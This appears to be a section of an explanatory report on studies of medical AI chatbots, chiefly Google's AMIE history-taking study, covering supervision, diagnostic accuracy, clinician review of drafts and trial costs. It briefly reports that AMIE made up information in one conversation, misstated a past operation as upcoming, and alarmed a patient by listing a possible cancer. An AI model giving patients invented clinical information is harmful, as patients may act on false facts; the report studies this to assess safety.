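The anaemic man could answer every question about his haemoglobin and ferritin correctly and still not know that he needed a referral, so even an accurate explanation would not be enough for him.

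### A chatbot before the clinic visit

Researchers from Google and a Boston hospital studied patients' use of a chatbot called AMIE in ordinary care. They published the study in *The Lancet* in October 2026, after describing it in a March preprint, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026). AMIE asked patients about their symptoms up to five days before an urgent primary care appointment. It then gave them a list of possible diagnoses and, if they asked, next steps to discuss with their doctor.

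A hundred patients finished the chat, and 98 of them also had the appointment. A physician watched every chat live and could stop it if the patient was at risk, became very distressed or asked to end it, or if the conversation could cause clinical harm. No chat met these criteria, but with only 100 chats, the true rate of stops could still plausibly be as high as 3%.

The supervising physicians didn't stop any of the chats, but at least one contained an error. After each chat, the physician spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes. The preprint lists three remarks from these conversations. One clarified symptoms to rule out an emergency, one explained when to seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

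Reports of the *Lancet* version give higher counts. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, physicians added clinical information in five conversations, and AMIE made something up in one. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians corrected or supplemented up to six chats. Because of these corrections, it is impossible to know what patients would have done with AMIE's words alone.

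Hits Radio reports that a doctor later rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had made the patient anxious by listing a possible cancer. NOHARM's score would miss this kind of harm.

The correct diagnosis was first on AMIE's list for 56% of patients, in the top three for 75%, and in the top seven for 90%. Brodeur and colleagues took the correct diagnosis from each patient's records eight weeks later. No diagnostic test had confirmed it in 52 of the 98 cases, so it often rested on a doctor's judgment. That doctor may have read AMIE's list before the visit, which could have made their diagnoses agree more often.

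AMIE also wrote a full management plan for each patient, but the researchers kept it from patients and doctors. Physicians who did not know who wrote each plan rated AMIE's and the doctors' similarly for safety and appropriateness. The doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective, but the doctors had the advantage of being able to examine the patient, see the medical record and read AMIE's chat. AMIE had no access to the record, so the study provides little evidence about its advice on test results.

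A Google blog post, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), highlights a possible benefit that the preprint supports mainly with interviews and surveys. Doctors said that patients arrived better prepared and that it was easier to build rapport. The study had no comparison group of similar patients who had not used AMIE, so nobody can tell how much of this came from the chatbot.

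The sample also left out people for whom mistakes might be more likely or more serious. Brodeur and colleagues excluded patients who were pregnant, had mental health complaints or needed emergency care. Patients had to have English listed as their main language and use a computer rather than a phone. Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the study. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs, told Hits Radio that the study cannot show how safe the approach would be without such close supervision.

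### When a clinician is supposed to check the answer

A hospital can have a model draft an explanation of a test result for a clinician to edit before the patient sees it. This review protects patients only if the clinician has time to read the draft and notices what is wrong or missing.

In the Boston study, doctors returned surveys for 60 visits, and in 16 of them (27%) they had not had a chance to read AMIE's chat or summary beforehand. Research staff emailed the chats to them, so doctors might read the material more often if the tool were built into the hospital's record system. When doctors had read it, they found it helpful in 33 of 44 visits, and in 57% of those visits they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. They did not say whether the change improved the patient's care.

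Clinicians may find errors harder to notice as drafts improve, and omissions are especially easy to miss. Wu and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it properly. If 0.9% of drafts contain a clinically significant error, a clinician will read about 110 drafts without such an error for each draft that has one.

An evaluation of such a tool would therefore need to compare the model's drafts with the versions patients receive. It should count the errors clinicians removed, missed or introduced. Grading only one version would not show how the clinician's check affects the reports or how much patients depend on it. Alabed and colleagues also call for tests of how simplified reports affect clinical work and patients' outcomes.

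### How close the studies come to advice on a report

The studies that used real reports tested explanation, while those that tested decisions or plans used other material.

| Study | Users | Main outcome | Difference from advice on a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 101 physicians | Quality of written plans | Cases include a history and a doctor's question |
| Bean and colleagues | 1,298 members of the public | Condition and next step chosen | Invented scenarios about symptoms |
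| Alarifi and colleagues | 803 people online | Quiz score and anxiety | One real report, explained without personal advice |
| TUM | 200 patients with cancer | Reading time and ratings | CT reports, simplified without a test of what to do next |
| Brodeur and colleagues | 98 clinic patients | Safety stops, ratings and diagnoses | Conversations about symptoms, with live supervision |

Bean and colleagues came closest to measuring whether people chose the right next step. None of the five studies measured whether patients' health improved. A more direct test would take patients who had just received a report, randomly assign them to use either a chatbot or their usual sources, and record whether they arranged the right follow-up in time.

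### What trials cost, and why the models change first

A trial would have to be large to detect harm. If 0.9% of simplified reports contained a clinically significant error and a clinician's check halved that rate, a trial would need about 5,200 reports in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Injuries to patients are presumably rarer than errors in the text, so a trial that counted injuries would have to be larger still. This may be one reason researchers measure understanding or the quality of a plan instead.

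Studies in clinics also take a lot of staff time. Brodeur and colleagues took about seven months to complete 100 chats at a clinic that scheduled 1,452 urgent visits in that period. Recruitment was so slow that they raised the payment to patients from $25 to $50. Seven physicians took turns supervising the chats, and three physicians then rated each case.

The last patients took part in November 2025, but Schaekermann did not announce the *Lancet* publication until October 2026, about 18 months after the study began. The model also changed during the study. After 50 chats, the team switched AMIE from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were too slow. They expected little loss of quality, but the published averages combine results from both versions.

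The NOHARM study was quicker because the physicians worked from written cases, with no patients to follow. Even so, Wu and colleagues had already tested GPT-5.5 on the benchmark by the time they reported the results for GPT-5.4. Reviews lag further behind. GPT-4 was the most common model in the studies that Alabed and colleagues combined in 2026.

Some findings may still hold for newer models. A doctor who has no time to read a summary of a chat won't learn what it contains, whichever model wrote it. Other findings could change quickly, since a newer model might ask the anaemic man for his age before giving advice. Researchers can run people's saved questions through each new model to see whether the answers improve. But they can't tell from old conversations how the same people would have replied to a new question, or whether they would have followed better advice.
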